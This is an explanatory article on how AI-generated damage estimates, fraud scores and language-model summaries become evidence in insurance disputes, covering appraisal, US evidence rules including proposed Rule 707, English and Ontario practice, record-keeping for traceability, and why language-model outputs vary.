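# Human verification and traceability of AI-generated evidence in insurance disputes

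## How AI output becomes evidence in an insurance dispute

Insurers use artificial intelligence (AI) to estimate damage from photographs, score claims for possible fraud, summarise medical records and recommend whether to pay a claim. Policyholders and the experts whom both sides hire can use some of the same tools. When the two sides disagree about a claim, someone has to show how the AI system produced its result, how often such results are wrong, and whether a person checked this one. Traceability is the ability to follow a result back through its inputs, the model version, the settings and instructions, the intermediate outputs and any human edits. Human verification is a person's check of an AI output against the underlying material before anyone relies on it. The law discussed here is mostly from the United States, where the states regulate insurance and the policy itself sets much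 of the procedure for a dispute.

### The course of a property claim

Suppose a hailstorm damages a roof, and the owner's policy follows a standard homeowners form, the Insurance Services Office's *HO 00 03 10 00* (1999). The owner must promptly notify the insurer, show it the damage and protect the house from further damage. If the insurer asks for a proof of loss, the owner has 60 days to send one, signed and sworn, with detailed repair estimates.

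AI output can enter the claim file on the first day. A chatbot may take the report, and software may assign the claim to an adjuster, the person who investigates and values the loss for the insurer. A fraud model may mark the claim for investigation or quick payment. On the owner's side, a contractor may run photographs through estimating software, or the owner may have a language model draft the inventory of damaged belongings. The owner still swears to the result. The policy form also withdraws coverage from an insured who has made false statements relating to the insurance. Many courts require intent, but signing a machine-drafted inventory that contains an invented item is still risky.

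The next step is adjustment, in which the insurer inspects the damage and puts a price on it. *The Field Inspection Gap* (2026), a trade article in Claims Journal, reports that in many companies the inspector now only documents conditions, while someone elsewhere decides coverage, value and settlement. These decisions therefore depend more on photographs, and an image model may analyze them, or aerial images of the house, before any person does. The article warns that photographs often fail to show the property's condition before the storm and the subtler signs of what caused the damage, and that no model can fill in what the inspector didn't capture. This is practitioners' opinion rather than measurement, but an opposing expert can check any particular file for these gaps.

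The payment can also depend on depreciation, not just damage. Except for small repairs, the form limits payment on a building to its actual cash value (roughly, replacement cost less depreciation) until the owner has finished the repairs. Software that overstates a roof's age can therefore reduce the first payment even if it counts every hail strike correctly.

The insurer then pays the claim in full, pays less than the owner asked, or denies the claim, perhaps in a letter that a language model drafted. A denial is usually about coverage. For example, the policy covers hail, but the insurer attributes the damage to wear. When the insurer pays less, it accepts coverage but disputes the amount. The difference matters because a dispute about the amount can go to appraisal, a procedure in the policy for settling the size of a loss without a lawsuit.

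Under the standard form, either side may demand appraisal. Each side then has 20 days to choose a competent and impartial appraiser, and the two appraisers choose an umpire. If they cannot agree on one within 15 days, a judge chooses. The appraisers set the amount of loss separately and submit any differences to the umpire. A figure that any two of the three accept becomes the amount of the loss. Each side pays its own appraiser and half of the other costs. The clause has no rules on testimony, how appraisers reach their figures, or whether they must give reasons. An AI estimate can therefore determine the value of a roof without anyone having to defend the software.

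Texas requires an appraisal clause in home and personal car policies. Under the Texas Legislature's *Appraisal of Disputed Losses* (2025), the appraised amount binds both sides unless there was fraud, accident, a material mistake relevant to the appraisal, or an award made without authority. A faulty AI measurement that the appraisers relied on might qualify as a material mistake, but the chapter does not define the term, so courts will probably have to decide.

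How often any of this happens is less clear than the trade press suggests. Claims Journal's *The Future of Appraisal and the Rising Standard of Competency* (2026) calls appraisal the first real battleground in disputed losses. The Texas Department of Insurance's *Appraisal Requirements* (2026), a set of proposed rules, reports from the department's own data that only a small percentage of claims involve a demand for appraisal, almost always by the policyholder. Both can be true, since most claims never become disputes. Appraisal can also take months. About three quarters of residential awards made without an umpire came within 120 days of the demand, but half of those involving an umpire took longer than 193 days. The proposed rules would also require appraisers of damaged dwellings to have relevant training or experience in construction, repair or estimating.

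Appraisal is not supposed to decide coverage. FEMA, which runs federal flood insurance, rules out appraisal for coverage issues in its guidance *Section VII. General Conditions*. In practice, coverage and the amount of loss are hard to separate, and an image model makes this harder because one printed report may contain both a label such as "hail" or "wear", which concerns the cause of the damage, and a measured area, which concerns the amount. The Florida Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that trial courts may compel appraisal before they resolve coverage, according to the same Claims Journal article, so a court may learn the price of the damage before it decides whether the policy covers it.

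If these steps don't resolve the dispute, the owner can sue. The standard form requires the owner to do so within two years of the loss. The usual claim is breach of contract. The owner may add a claim for bad faith, meaning that the insurer handled or denied the claim unreasonably, and many states allow damages beyond the policy benefit for bad faith. By then the AI outputs from intake and adjustment are months or years old, and the software may have changed.

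A health claim follows a different route. Many treatments need prior authorization, which is the insurer's approval before care begins, and a model may help decide whether the request meets clinical criteria. After treatment, software may check billing codes, eligibility and signs of fraud. A patient whose request or claim is denied usually appeals to the insurer first, may then be able to seek an independent external review, and goes to court only after that. These disputes do not go to appraisal because they are normally about whether the patient needed the care. For most employer plans, a federal statute, ERISA, displaces state bad-faith claims.

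### How the tools produce their results

An image classifier processes a digital photograph as a grid of pixels, each with values for red, green and blue. Developers train the model on photographs that people have labelled, for instance as "hail strike" or "no damage". An algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, so that its outputs better match those labels. For a new photograph, the model calculates a score for each label, such as 0.83 for hail, and the software reports hail if the score is above a threshold that someone has chosen. Other software measures the affected area and multiplies it by prices for labour and materials.

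The final dollar figure therefore depends on the labels in the training data, the quality of the photograph, the threshold and the price list, and a challenger can dispute any of them. If the threshold in this example were raised from 0.8 to 0.9, the system would no longer report hail damage on the same roof. Only a test on roofs whose condition is already known can establish how accurate the damage estimates are, because a score of 0.83 does not mean that 83% of such findings are correct.

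Fraud scores and predictions of medical need often come from related methods that use records instead of images. A typical fraud model learns which patterns in past claims accompanied suspected or proven fraud, then scores a new claim by how closely it resembles them. A close resemblance may justify further investigation, but it does not show that the policyholder lied. A prediction of medical need, such as how many days a patient will need in a nursing facility, is similarly based on what happened to earlier patients with comparable records, and the current patient may differ from them in ways the records do not capture.

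A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. Its input is the user's instructions, called a prompt, plus any documents supplied. The model splits this input into tokens, calculates how probable each possible next token is, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats. The calculation uses weights, which are numbers set by training on very large amounts of writing, usually followed by further training to follow instructions. If the selection involves chance, the same prompt and medical chart can yield two different summaries.

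A language model favours text that is likely given what came before, and likely text is sometimes false. Mitton and Smith's *Generative AI EU Market Survey* (2026) defines a hallucination as "plausible but inaccurate or fabricated output". In a claim file, it might be a diagnosis that is not in the chart or an exclusion that is not in the policy. The false sentence reads as smoothly as the true ones around it, so a reviewer who reads only the summary has little chance of noticing it. Many insurers use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant passages in the company's documents and adds them to the prompt. This gives the model better material and the reviewer something to check against, but the model can still misstate a passage or leave out the one that mattered.

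### How widely insurers use them

The best counts of insurers' AI use come from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which US state regulators coordinate. The NAIC has surveyed insurers one line of business at a time. *Artificial Intelligence and Insurance Regulation* (Cole, Fier and Marzen, 2026) compiles the results. A regulators' memorandum, *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis* (Humphreys, 2025), gives a fuller account for health insurers. The percentages below include insurers that were only planning or exploring a use of AI.

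| Line of business | Survey year | Insurers answering | Any AI | AI in claims | AI in fraud detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal car | 2021 | 193 | 88% | 80% | 58% |
| Home | 2023 | 194 | 70% | 60% | 55% |
| Health | 2025 | 93 | 92% | 54% | 65% |

*The overall health figure is from Humphreys; the rest are from Cole and colleagues.*

The car survey is five years old. The health survey counted some long-established statistical models as AI, which the car and home surveys did not, so its 92% is not comparable with the figures above it. The NAIC puts the share of health insurers already using AI at 84%. The home figure needs the most qualification, because the most common use of AI in home claims was subrogation, the recovery of money from whoever caused the loss, and only about 23% of insurers were actually using it for that. Nearly half of car insurers already used AI as a source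 of information for adjusters. In claims and fraud work generally, Cole and colleagues report that insurers more often used AI to support a person's decision than to replace it. A survey of companies cannot show whether that person resists automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation.

In the health survey, 52 companies reported AI use in approving prior-authorization requests for individual plans, and nine reported it in denying them, according to Humphreys, though these counts may include planned uses. An insurer can fairly cite this as evidence that its software mostly speeds up approvals, but the software may still influence denials, because the person who receives a request it did not approve may know what it concluded.

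Insurers' use of language models has grown since the older surveys. EIOPA (2026), the European Union's insurance supervisor, surveyed 347 insurers in 25 countries and found that nearly two thirds used generative AI, mostly at the proof-of-concept stage. Internal uses included extracting data from medical reports, and insurers named hallucination as the leading risk.

These surveys questioned insurers but not policyholders, their lawyers or their experts, so AI use by those groups is much harder to estimate, though anyone can ask a public chatbot to summarise a medical file. US regulators are meanwhile asking insurers for more detail. PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance* (2026) reports that twelve states were piloting a common set of questions about insurers' AI systems, for use in examinations and inquiries.

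### Admissibility, weight and the burden of proof

Once a dispute reaches court, a judge may have to decide whether a piece of evidence is admissible, meaning whether it can be heard at all. The jury, or the judge in a trial without one, then decides the evidence's weight, meaning how persuasive it is. If nobody can show that a hail classifier works on tile roofs, the owner of a tile roof can argue that its output should be excluded. If the classifier is sound but two of the forty photographs were blurred, the court will more likely admit the estimate and let the other side challenge it on cross-examination. In many cases the parties dispute whether a flaw affects admissibility or only weight, and a party whose only evidence of the amount is excluded may lose before trial.

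There are also two separate burdens of proof. The party offering evidence generally has to show that it is admissible. On the claim itself, the policyholder as a rule has to prove the amount of the loss and that it falls within the policy, while the insurer has to prove any exclusion it relies on. Who bears each burden depends on how the AI output is used in the case.

Experts often use AI before giving an opinion. An engineer might have a classifier count hail strikes, or a physician might have a language model summarise ten years of records. This is AI-assisted expert evidence, and the side that calls the expert must satisfy the judge that the opinion is reliable enough to hear. If the court excludes the owner's expert, the owner may have no proof of the amount of the loss. Unless the insurer needs its own expert to prove that a policy exclusion applies, it loses less when the court excludes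 that expert, because the owner still has to prove the loss.

A party sometimes offers AI output without an expert, for example by attaching a software estimate to a motion or introducing it through an adjuster who ran the program but cannot explain it. That party must at least show that the output is what they claim it is, and may also have to show that the system produces reliable results. The opponent has nobody to cross-examine about the system's training data or threshold.

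In other cases the parties dispute a claim decision that an algorithm made or recommended. The best-known examples are lawsuits over automated denials of health care. The algorithm may hardly matter in a simple contract claim. If the policy covers the roof, the insurer owes the money whether software or a careful adjuster refused it. In a bad-faith claim, how the insurer reached its decision is a central issue. Under the test Pennsylvania's supreme court set out in *Rancosky v. Washington National Insurance Company* (Baer, 2017), the policyholder must show that the insurer had no reasonable basis for denying benefits and that it knew this or recklessly disregarded it. The evidence must be clear and convincing, a higher standard than the usual "more likely than not". Other states use different tests, and a minority accept negligence.

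An insurer can offer the same fraud score as proof of fraud or to explain why it opened an investigation. The score needs to be accurate to prove fraud, but to justify the investigation, the insurer mainly needs to show that relying on the score was reasonable at the time. The policyholder, who has to prove that relying on it was unreasonable, usually starts without the records, and the insurer may not have all of them either. About 16% of the home insurers in the NAIC survey reported using outside data or models under contracts that limited what they could disclose, even to regulators.

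## Which legal test the AI output must pass

A US court can apply a demanding test or a fairly lenient one to the same AI output, depending on who presents it. Suppose hail falls on a house with a 3,000-square-foot tile roof, and the owner claims $90,000 to replace the roof. The insurer's software analyzes forty photographs, attributes 200 square feet of the damage to hail and the rest to wear, and prices the hail damage at $6,000. The policy excludes wear, but the insurer has to prove that the exclusion applies, so it wants the jury to see the software's report. It can call an engineer who used the report in forming an opinion, or the adjuster who uploaded the photographs and printed the result.

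This dispute involves more than $75,000, so it can go to federal court if the owner and the insurer are from different states. The Federal Rules of Evidence would then apply. Smaller disputes usually stay in state court under that state's own rules, many of which closely follow the federal ones. Appraisers don't have to follow either set of rules.

### If an engineer presents the report

Rule 702 covers expert testimony. The witness needs relevant knowledge, skill, experience, training or education, and the party calling the witness must show the judge that:

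1. the expert's specialised knowledge will help the jury understand the evidence or decide a fact;
2. the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data;
3. the testimony comes from reliable principles and methods; and
4. the opinion reflects a reliable application of those principles and methods to the facts of the case.

The judge must find it more likely than not that each of these requirements is met, a standard called preponderance of the evidence. The Supreme Court had required this standard for such preliminary questions since 1987. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) recounts that many courts nevertheless treated the requirements of Rule 702 as questions of how much weight the evidence deserves and left them to the jury, so a 2023 amendment wrote the standard into the rule. Furman, a federal judge, chairs the committee, which drafts changes to the evidence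 rules. If the evidence is evenly balanced on whether the software can tell hail damage from wear on tile, the judge should exclude an opinion that depends on that ability.

On the third requirement, judges usually start from the factors in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, a 1993 Supreme Court case about whether a drug caused birth defects. They consider:

- whether anyone can test the method, and has done so;
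- whether it has gone through peer review and publication;
- its known or potential error rate;
- whether standards control how people use it; and
- whether the relevant scientific community generally accepts it.

An expert can do badly on one factor and still testify. In *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999), the Court extended the judge's screening role to engineers and other technical experts.

In the roof case, the first requirement is easy to meet, because most jurors cannot tell a hail strike from an old crack. The second depends on the photographs. If none of the forty shows the north slope, the engineer has little basis for a total of 200 square feet. The third requires evidence that this classifier separates hail from wear on tile, and an accuracy figure measured on asphalt shingles would be weak support. For the fourth, the engineer should know which software version ran and at what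 threshold, and should have checked at least some of its labels against the roof.

A roofing engineer may know nothing about how the developer trained the classifier. Rule 703 lets an expert rely on material even if it is inadmissible, as long as other experts in the field would reasonably rely on it, so the insurer can argue that engineers routinely use such software. But routine use doesn't prove that the software works. An engineer who has only read the printout adds little to it. Testimony is much safer from exclusion when the engineer inspected the roof and used the program only to count and measure, because the judge can then admit the opinion on cause even after rejecting the classifier.

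Some states, including New York, Pennsylvania and Illinois, apply versions of an older test from *Frye v. United States*, a 1923 decision that excluded the results of an early lie detector. Under *Frye*, a novel scientific method must have gained general acceptance in its field. The parties often argue about which field counts. Computer scientists may accept image classifiers in general, while roofing engineers have no settled view on using them to tell hail damage from wear. In 2024 a trial court in Washington, another *Frye* state, excluded a video that the defence in a criminal case had enhanced with AI, because forensic video analysts did not generally accept the tool. The court also objected to the tool's "opaque methods" (Quinn Emanuel, *Adapting the Rules of Evidence for the Age of AI*, 2025). Texas and Florida, where many storm claims arise, follow *Daubert* or a similar test.

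### If the adjuster presents the report

The adjuster can testify to uploading the photographs on a certain day and printing the report, but cannot explain the training data or the threshold. Rule 702 regulates expert testimony, and the adjuster does not claim to be an expert. Furman describes the same problem when a party offers a facial recognition result through someone who merely "pressed the button". The committee thinks Rule 702 does not clearly apply in that situation.

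The insurer must still authenticate the report by showing that it is what the insurer claims, but Rule 901(a) sets a low bar. The judge decides only whether a reasonable jury could find the report genuine. Rule 901(b)(9) offers one way to authenticate machine output, which is to present evidence "describing a process or system and showing that it produces an accurate result". For the roof report, someone would have to describe how the software turns photographs into labels, areas and prices, and show that the results are accurate. The adjuster might be able to describe the process roughly but could not show that the results are accurate.

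The insurer may not need Rule 901(b)(9). If it claims only that the document is the program's printout, the adjuster's own knowledge may be enough under Rule 901(b)(1), which does not require proof that the program is accurate. Under Rule 902(13), a qualified person can certify the output in writing, so no witness has to authenticate it. The owner may still object that the result is unreliable, but it is unclear which rule, if any, then requires the insurer to prove that it is reliable.

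A Texas Law Review essay, *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, examined how federal courts have used the rule. It found only nineteen relevant opinions from January 2020 to April 2026, twelve of them in civil cases. The courts found the evidence admissible, or potentially so, in twelve of the nineteen. Nearly all the disputes involved fairly complex electronics such as phones, computers and GPS trackers. The party offering the evidence had relied on Rule 901(b)(9) in only two cases, while thirteen opinions mentioned testimony from a witness with knowledge as an alternative.

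One of the nineteen concerned Google Earth images of a plaintiff's roof. The federal court in Louisiana followed an earlier appeals court, which had said that a party offering such images "would have to establish Google Earth's reliability and accuracy". This requires much more than showing that the images came from Google Earth. Other courts also considered the accuracy of an Apple AirTag and of movement data from a UPS truck. The homeowner can cite these decisions to argue that the insurer must prove its software works before the printout counts as authentic.

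The essay criticizes the rule for mixing authenticity with reliability, and the evidence scholar Edward Imwinkelried has called for the rule's repeal. The committee's reporter, the law professor Daniel Capra, agrees that the reliability language is misplaced but advised against repeal for now, because parties may need the rule for simple devices such as electronic scales. Nineteen opinions are also a weak basis for predicting what a trial judge will do. Judges decide many objections without writing an opinion, so the study does not measure how often software output reaches a jury without proof of accuracy.

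The owner can also object under Rule 701, which bars an ordinary witness from giving an opinion that rests on specialised knowledge, and argue that the adjuster is presenting an expert opinion as ordinary testimony. The insurer will answer that the adjuster is giving no opinion and only reporting what the program printed. A hearsay objection is also weak, because the rule generally stops witnesses from repeating what other people said out of court as proof that it was true, and this output came from software rather than a person.

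Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, proposes extending the definition of hearsay to statements by AI, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026). The adjuster could then repeat the software's finding only under an exception to the hearsay rule. The insurer would probably try the business records exception, which a judge can refuse if the opponent shows that the record is untrustworthy. To make that showing, the homeowner would have to challenge software that only the insurer and its vendor can examine.

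These objections matter much less if the owner sues for bad faith and offers the same report only to show what the insurer knew when it refused to pay. The owner then mainly has to prove that the insurer had the report at the time.

### Proposed Rule 707

The committee has studied AI evidence since 2023. It decided not to change Rule 702, partly because it had just amended that rule, and in August 2025 it published a proposed Rule 707 for public comment. Under the proposal, machine-generated evidence offered without an expert would have to meet the four requirements of Rule 702 if the same content would count as expert testimony coming from a person. The insurer could no longer avoid those requirements by calling the adjuster to testify instead of an expert.

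Furman's committee received 59 written comments on the rule by the February 2026 deadline. Three supported the rule without reservation, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. On May 7, 2026, the committee chose not to advance the rule and to use a revised version as the basis for further study.

| | Text of August 2025 | Redraft of May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence covered | "Machine-generated" evidence | Products of AI, meaning a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people define |
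| Proof required | Rule 702's requirements, by cross-reference | The same requirements, written out |
| Expert to explain the system | No express requirement | Ordinarily required; other proof allowed in exceptional circumstances |
| Notice to the other side | None in the text | Reasonable notice, so that the other side has a fair chance to respond |
| Exemption | Output of simple scientific instruments | Facts that a court can accept without proof, called judicial notice |

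Capra had prepared three versions. The strictest would have required an expert both to establish reliability before the judge and to face cross-examination at trial. Another required one only for the judge's decision on admissibility. Committee members preferred the version in the table, which leaves room for a system whose reliability someone can prove by other means, such as convincing validation tests. (Validation means testing a tool on cases whose right answers are known.)

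Under the draft note accompanying the redraft, judges would consider how well the training data represent the population in the case, whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances, and whether independent evaluators and the opposing party have access to it. They would also consider what records the system keeps or deletes and whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output. If nobody can explain how the system reached its output, the judge should usually exclude that output. The party offering it can still overcome this problem if an expert explains how the developer trained the system and shows, for instance through validation studies, that it rarely errs.

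Under the redraft, the insurer would have to give the homeowner notice of the roof report and would ordinarily need an expert on the software as well as the adjuster. The label "hail" is a prediction, so the definition of AI covers it. It is less clear whether the definition covers the last step, in which ordinary code multiplies 200 square feet by $30, but the price is useless to the insurer without the label. If the vendor had published strong independent tests on tile roofs, the insurer could argue for the exception, but it would still have to show that those tests resembled this case.

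The best argument for such a rule is that, without one, a party may gain by not calling an expert. An insurer whose engineer could not defend the software under Rule 702 might present the printout through the adjuster and avoid the test. The American College of Trial Lawyers' *Presentation with Hank D. Fellows Jr. on Proposed FRE 707* supports the rule because AI outputs often function like expert testimony. Grimm and Grossman (2026), a former federal judge and a scholar of law and computer science, also found features of the 2025 text helpful on reliability, though they wanted further rules on authentication.

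Some opponents feared that the rule would instead invite parties to dispense with experts. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) argued that the 2025 text would probably encourage unreliable evidence. Andrea Roth, a Berkeley law professor who helped shape the proposal, replied that "the status quo already allows this", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. Roth seems right about the law, since no current rule clearly blocks the adjuster's printout. A published procedure might still make lawyers more willing to proceed without an expert, but the redraft reduces that risk by normally requiring one.

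Others think the existing rules are enough. The American Bar Association called Rule 707 redundant because the rules on expert testimony already cover sophisticated computer analysis, according to *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) from Lexvisio, a directory of expert witnesses. The Department of Justice told the committee that the problem has yet to appear in court and that judges can already require an expert under Rule 611, which lets them control how parties present evidence. A federal public defender disagreed, saying that defenders already see such evidence in criminal cases, including output from software that copies a phone's contents and infers relationships from them. Most insurance claims never reach trial, so the gap probably affects them more in settlement talks, where the owner's lawyer has to guess whether a judge would admit the printout.

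The most common complaint about the 2025 text was that it covered too much. The American Association for Justice's *Proposed Rule 707 Machine Generated Evidence* (2026), a comment from the main association of plaintiffs' lawyers, warned that the rule could lead to reliability hearings for security video, location data and electronic health records, which courts now admit routinely. A nurse who checked a patient's chart for allergies, for example, could not vouch for the hospital's software. The association also doubted that a machine-learning system could satisfy a test written for people who can explain their methods.

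The change from "machine-generated" to "artificial intelligence" partly addresses this complaint. So does the condition, in both texts, that the evidence would be expert testimony if a person gave it. A finding that hail cracked the roof tiles meets that condition, but an ordinary photograph of the roof does not, even if the phone used AI to sharpen it. The Department of Justice still objected that many common tools combine AI with other technology, and that judges would disagree about which ones deserve judicial notice.

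The cost to poorer litigants is harder to assess. An owner who ran photographs through a contractor's app would ordinarily need an expert to explain the app, and in a small claim the expert's fee could consume much of the recovery. The redraft contains no exception for an owner who wants to use the insurer's own software output against it as proof of the damage. But if the insurer can present unexplained output, the owner has to pay an expert to attack it. The redraft would place the cost on whichever side offers the output, which in insurance disputes will often be the insurer. That might ease the pressure on owners to settle, but an owner who depends on AI to prove the amount of the loss could be worse off. Under Roth's reading of the redraft, the expert would cost somewhat less, because they could explain the system in a sworn statement without appearing in person.

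The committee planned to hear from AI specialists and litigators at its fall meeting, which Lexvisio dates to October 15, 2026. Before the meeting, Lawyers for Civil Justice, a group that represents companies and defence lawyers, asked in its *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* whether a party can meaningfully test AI output at trial when the judge has admitted it and no expert is there to cross-examine. The redraft leaves this question open. The draft note acknowledges the difficulty and suggests that judges consider warning jurors not to assume that a machine's output is reliable.

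Rule 707 is not in force and may never be. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's AI project, amid concerns about burdens on litigators, the slow pace of rulemaking and the definition of AI. If the committee goes ahead, it must publish the redraft for another round of comment. The rule could take effect in December 2029 at the earliest, according to *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*. For now, a homeowner's lawyer can use the draft note's questions when objecting to the adjuster's printout, but no judge has to apply them.

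### England and Ontario

English civil courts rely less on a threshold test of reliability. Under Part 35 of the Civil Procedure Rules, a party needs the court's permission to use expert evidence, and the court should allow only what the case reasonably requires. In the roof case, the judge might permit one engineer for each side or direct the parties to share a single expert. The judge can also exclude evidence that would otherwise be admissible. But judges almost always decide civil cases without a jury, so they have less reason to exclude doubtful evidence, and most arguments about reliability are about how much weight to give it.

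If the insurer offered the printout through the adjuster, an English judge might treat it as expert evidence that needs the court's permission, or might read it and give it little weight because nobody could explain it. English courts presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it was not, which favours the insurer. Critics say this presumption contributed to the wrongful convictions of sub-postmasters whose accounts showed false shortfalls in the Post Office's Horizon system. The presumption is also a poor guide to whether a classifier's output is correct, because a classifier can run exactly as its developer intended and still mistake wear for hail damage.

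Ontario's Civil Rules Committee has drafted rules that take a middle course, leaving much to the judge but listing what the judge may demand. *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* (Wilbur, 2026) describes the draft, drawing on a summary by Justice Peter Lauwers, the committee's chair. When a party acknowledges that AI produced some or all of an item of evidence, the court may require the party to identify the system, the training data, and the inputs and prompts, and to supply evidence that the system is valid and reliable. The drafters were particularly concerned about unrepresentative samples and about discrimination that Ontario's human rights law prohibits.

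The draft treats undisclosed AI material more severely. If a court finds that an item is AI-generated and the party did not acknowledge this, it will presume the item inadmissible. This part of the draft covers fabricated video and audio, among other things. An insurer with a genuine software report would be safest identifying it as AI output from the start.

Prompts were particularly difficult for the drafters because they may reveal a lawyer's strategy and may be privileged. The draft therefore gives the opponent no automatic right to see them. A party may withhold its prompts, but the judge may then refuse to admit the result. Lauwers distinguishes between asking an AI system to compare a worker's productivity with that of colleagues and asking it about the worker's *lack* of productivity. An insurer could similarly slant the result by asking a language model to list every sign of wear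 in a set of roof photographs without asking it to look for hail damage.

The committee had sent a heavily amended draft to Ontario's attorney general by early November 2026, and Lauwers expected revised text that month. Under the draft as Lauwers describes it, the adjuster could still present the roof report in Ontario, but the judge could require the insurer to produce the software information the adjuster lacks.

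## Keeping a record from which the result can be traced

The insurer can answer a judge's questions about the roof report only if someone recorded the answers when the software ran. By the time of trial, the adjuster may have left the company, and running the software again may give a different figure. To trace the $6,000 back to the photographs, an outside expert needs the items in this table.

| What to keep | Question it answers | If it is missing |
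|---|---|---|
| Source files, each with a hash | Which photographs and documents went in? | Nobody can show that the forty photographs in the file are the forty that the software analyzed |
| Date and time of each run | When did this result first exist? | The insurer cannot rebut a claim that it ran the estimate after deciding to deny |
| Model name and exact version | Which system produced the result? | An expert may test a newer model and learn little about this one |
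| Settings, such as threshold or temperature | How did the user or vendor configure it? | A rerun may differ for reasons nobody can identify |
| System prompt and user prompt | What did people ask the model to do? | Nobody can check whether the question was slanted |
| Retrieved documents | What did the software add to the prompt? | A reader cannot tell an invented exclusion from one in an outdated policy form |
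| Every output, including discarded ones | Did someone pick this result from several? | One run looks the same as the most favourable of ten |
| Human edits | Which words and figures came from a person? | Nobody knows whether the model or the adjuster made a mistake |
| Reviewer's name and reasons | Who checked the result, and against what? | The other side has nobody to question about the check |

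A hash is a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file's contents. SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any size into 64 characters. The same file always produces the same string, and changing one pixel produces a completely different one. Two years later, an expert can recalculate the hashes of the photographs and compare them with the record. A match means the files are the same, but not that the photographs are genuine or show this roof. The insurer should store the hashes somewhere that people who can replace the photographs cannot edit. Claims software often compresses photographs on upload, which changes the hash, so the record needs one hash for the original and one for the copy that the model received.

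The system prompt is the standing instructions that a vendor or insurer places before the user's input. An adjuster might ask a neutral question without knowing that the system prompt contains an instruction to attribute damage to wear unless impact marks are obvious. The exact wording matters too, so a prompt reconstructed from memory is a poor substitute for the original. Nicholson (2026), in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, sent the same prompts repeatedly to a small OpenAI model, and the number of different answers was 24% of the number of runs. With slightly reworded prompts, it was 57%. The test was small and compared the wording of the answers rather than their meaning.

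Retrieved documents are easy to overlook because the software selects them without the user seeing. In *LLM Output Drift*, Khatchadourian and Franco (2025) tested language models on financial tasks at IBM. They logged the version of the document collection and the passages behind each answer, so that an auditor can trace the answer even after the documents change. They also had to make the software supply the passages in a fixed order, because a different order could change the answer.

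### Logs, reruns, explanations and correctness

A log is a record of what happened. Claims that the result is reproducible, explainable or correct each need their own evidence, though lawyers and vendors sometimes offer a log as proof of them.

Suppose a complete log shows that at 14:02 on June 10 a vendor's language model attributed the roof damage to wear, and the vendor has since withdrawn that model. Nobody can rerun the step or find out which marks on the tiles led to the answer. The answer may also be wrong, since hail could have caused the damage.

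A result can be reproduced without a log of the original run. If the vendor still has the same version of the classifier and the insurer still has the photographs, anyone with access to both can rerun the analysis and get 200 square feet every time. But reproducing the result doesn't show what the adjuster ran in June, or how many times. It also doesn't show that the result is correct, because a classifier that mistakes lichen for hail damage will make the same mistake on every run.

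An engineer can partly explain a classifier's result by covering one area of a photograph at a time and watching how the score changes. This needs a copy of the model but no log, and it may reveal that the model reacts to any dark round spot, which is a reason to distrust it. Language models are harder to explain. If the adjuster asks one why it chose "wear", it generates new text, which may not describe the calculation behind the first answer. Reasoning that comes before the answer is not much more reliable as an explanation. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) had a legal expert read pairs of responses in which the same model reached opposite conclusions on the same question, and the expert found no unsound analysis in any of them.

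A roofer who lifts the tiles and finds 200 square feet of fresh cracks has good evidence that the estimate is right, even without a log, rerun or explanation. That evidence may be enough in a contract claim, but in a bad-faith claim the log matters too.

### Why the same prompt can give different answers

The most familiar cause is sampling. A language model gives each possible next token a raw score, and software converts the scores into probabilities. In the standard formula, *z* is a token's score and *T* is a setting called temperature:

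P(token *i*) = exp(*zᵢ* / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*zⱼ* / *T*)

Suppose the only possible tokens are "hail", with a score of 2, and "wear", with a score of 1. At a temperature of 1, "hail" has a probability of 73%, so roughly one run in four produces "wear". At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "hail" rises to 88%. At zero, the formula would divide by zero, so the software takes the token with the highest score.

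Temperature zero should therefore produce the same answer every time. However, *M-GATE* (2026), a language benchmark, notes that certain reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, don't allow this setting. Where users can choose it, answers still vary because of rounding.

Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. With three significant digits, 1,230 + 4 rounds to 1,230, and adding another 4 gives 1,230 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,230 + 8 rounds to 1,240. A large language model does billions of such additions for each token.

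On a hosted service, the order of the additions depends partly on how busy the server is. The server processes many customers' requests together in a batch, and the software divides up the sums differently depending on the batch's size. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, identifies this as the main reason that hosted models' outputs vary at temperature zero. The effect is usually too small to matter. But if two tokens are nearly tied, it can change which one scores higher, and the model then generates the rest of its answer from different text.

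The company sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large open model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 matched for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City", both of which are true. When the company changed the software so that batch size no longer affected the order of addition, all 1,000 answers were identical. The modified software was slower. In a test on a smaller model, its fastest version took 42 seconds, compared with 26 for the standard software.

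That fix does not guarantee the same answer on a different type of chip, though *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) describes a method that does. An insurer can adopt such methods if it runs its own model, but if it uses a hosted service, it usually has to accept whatever the vendor runs.

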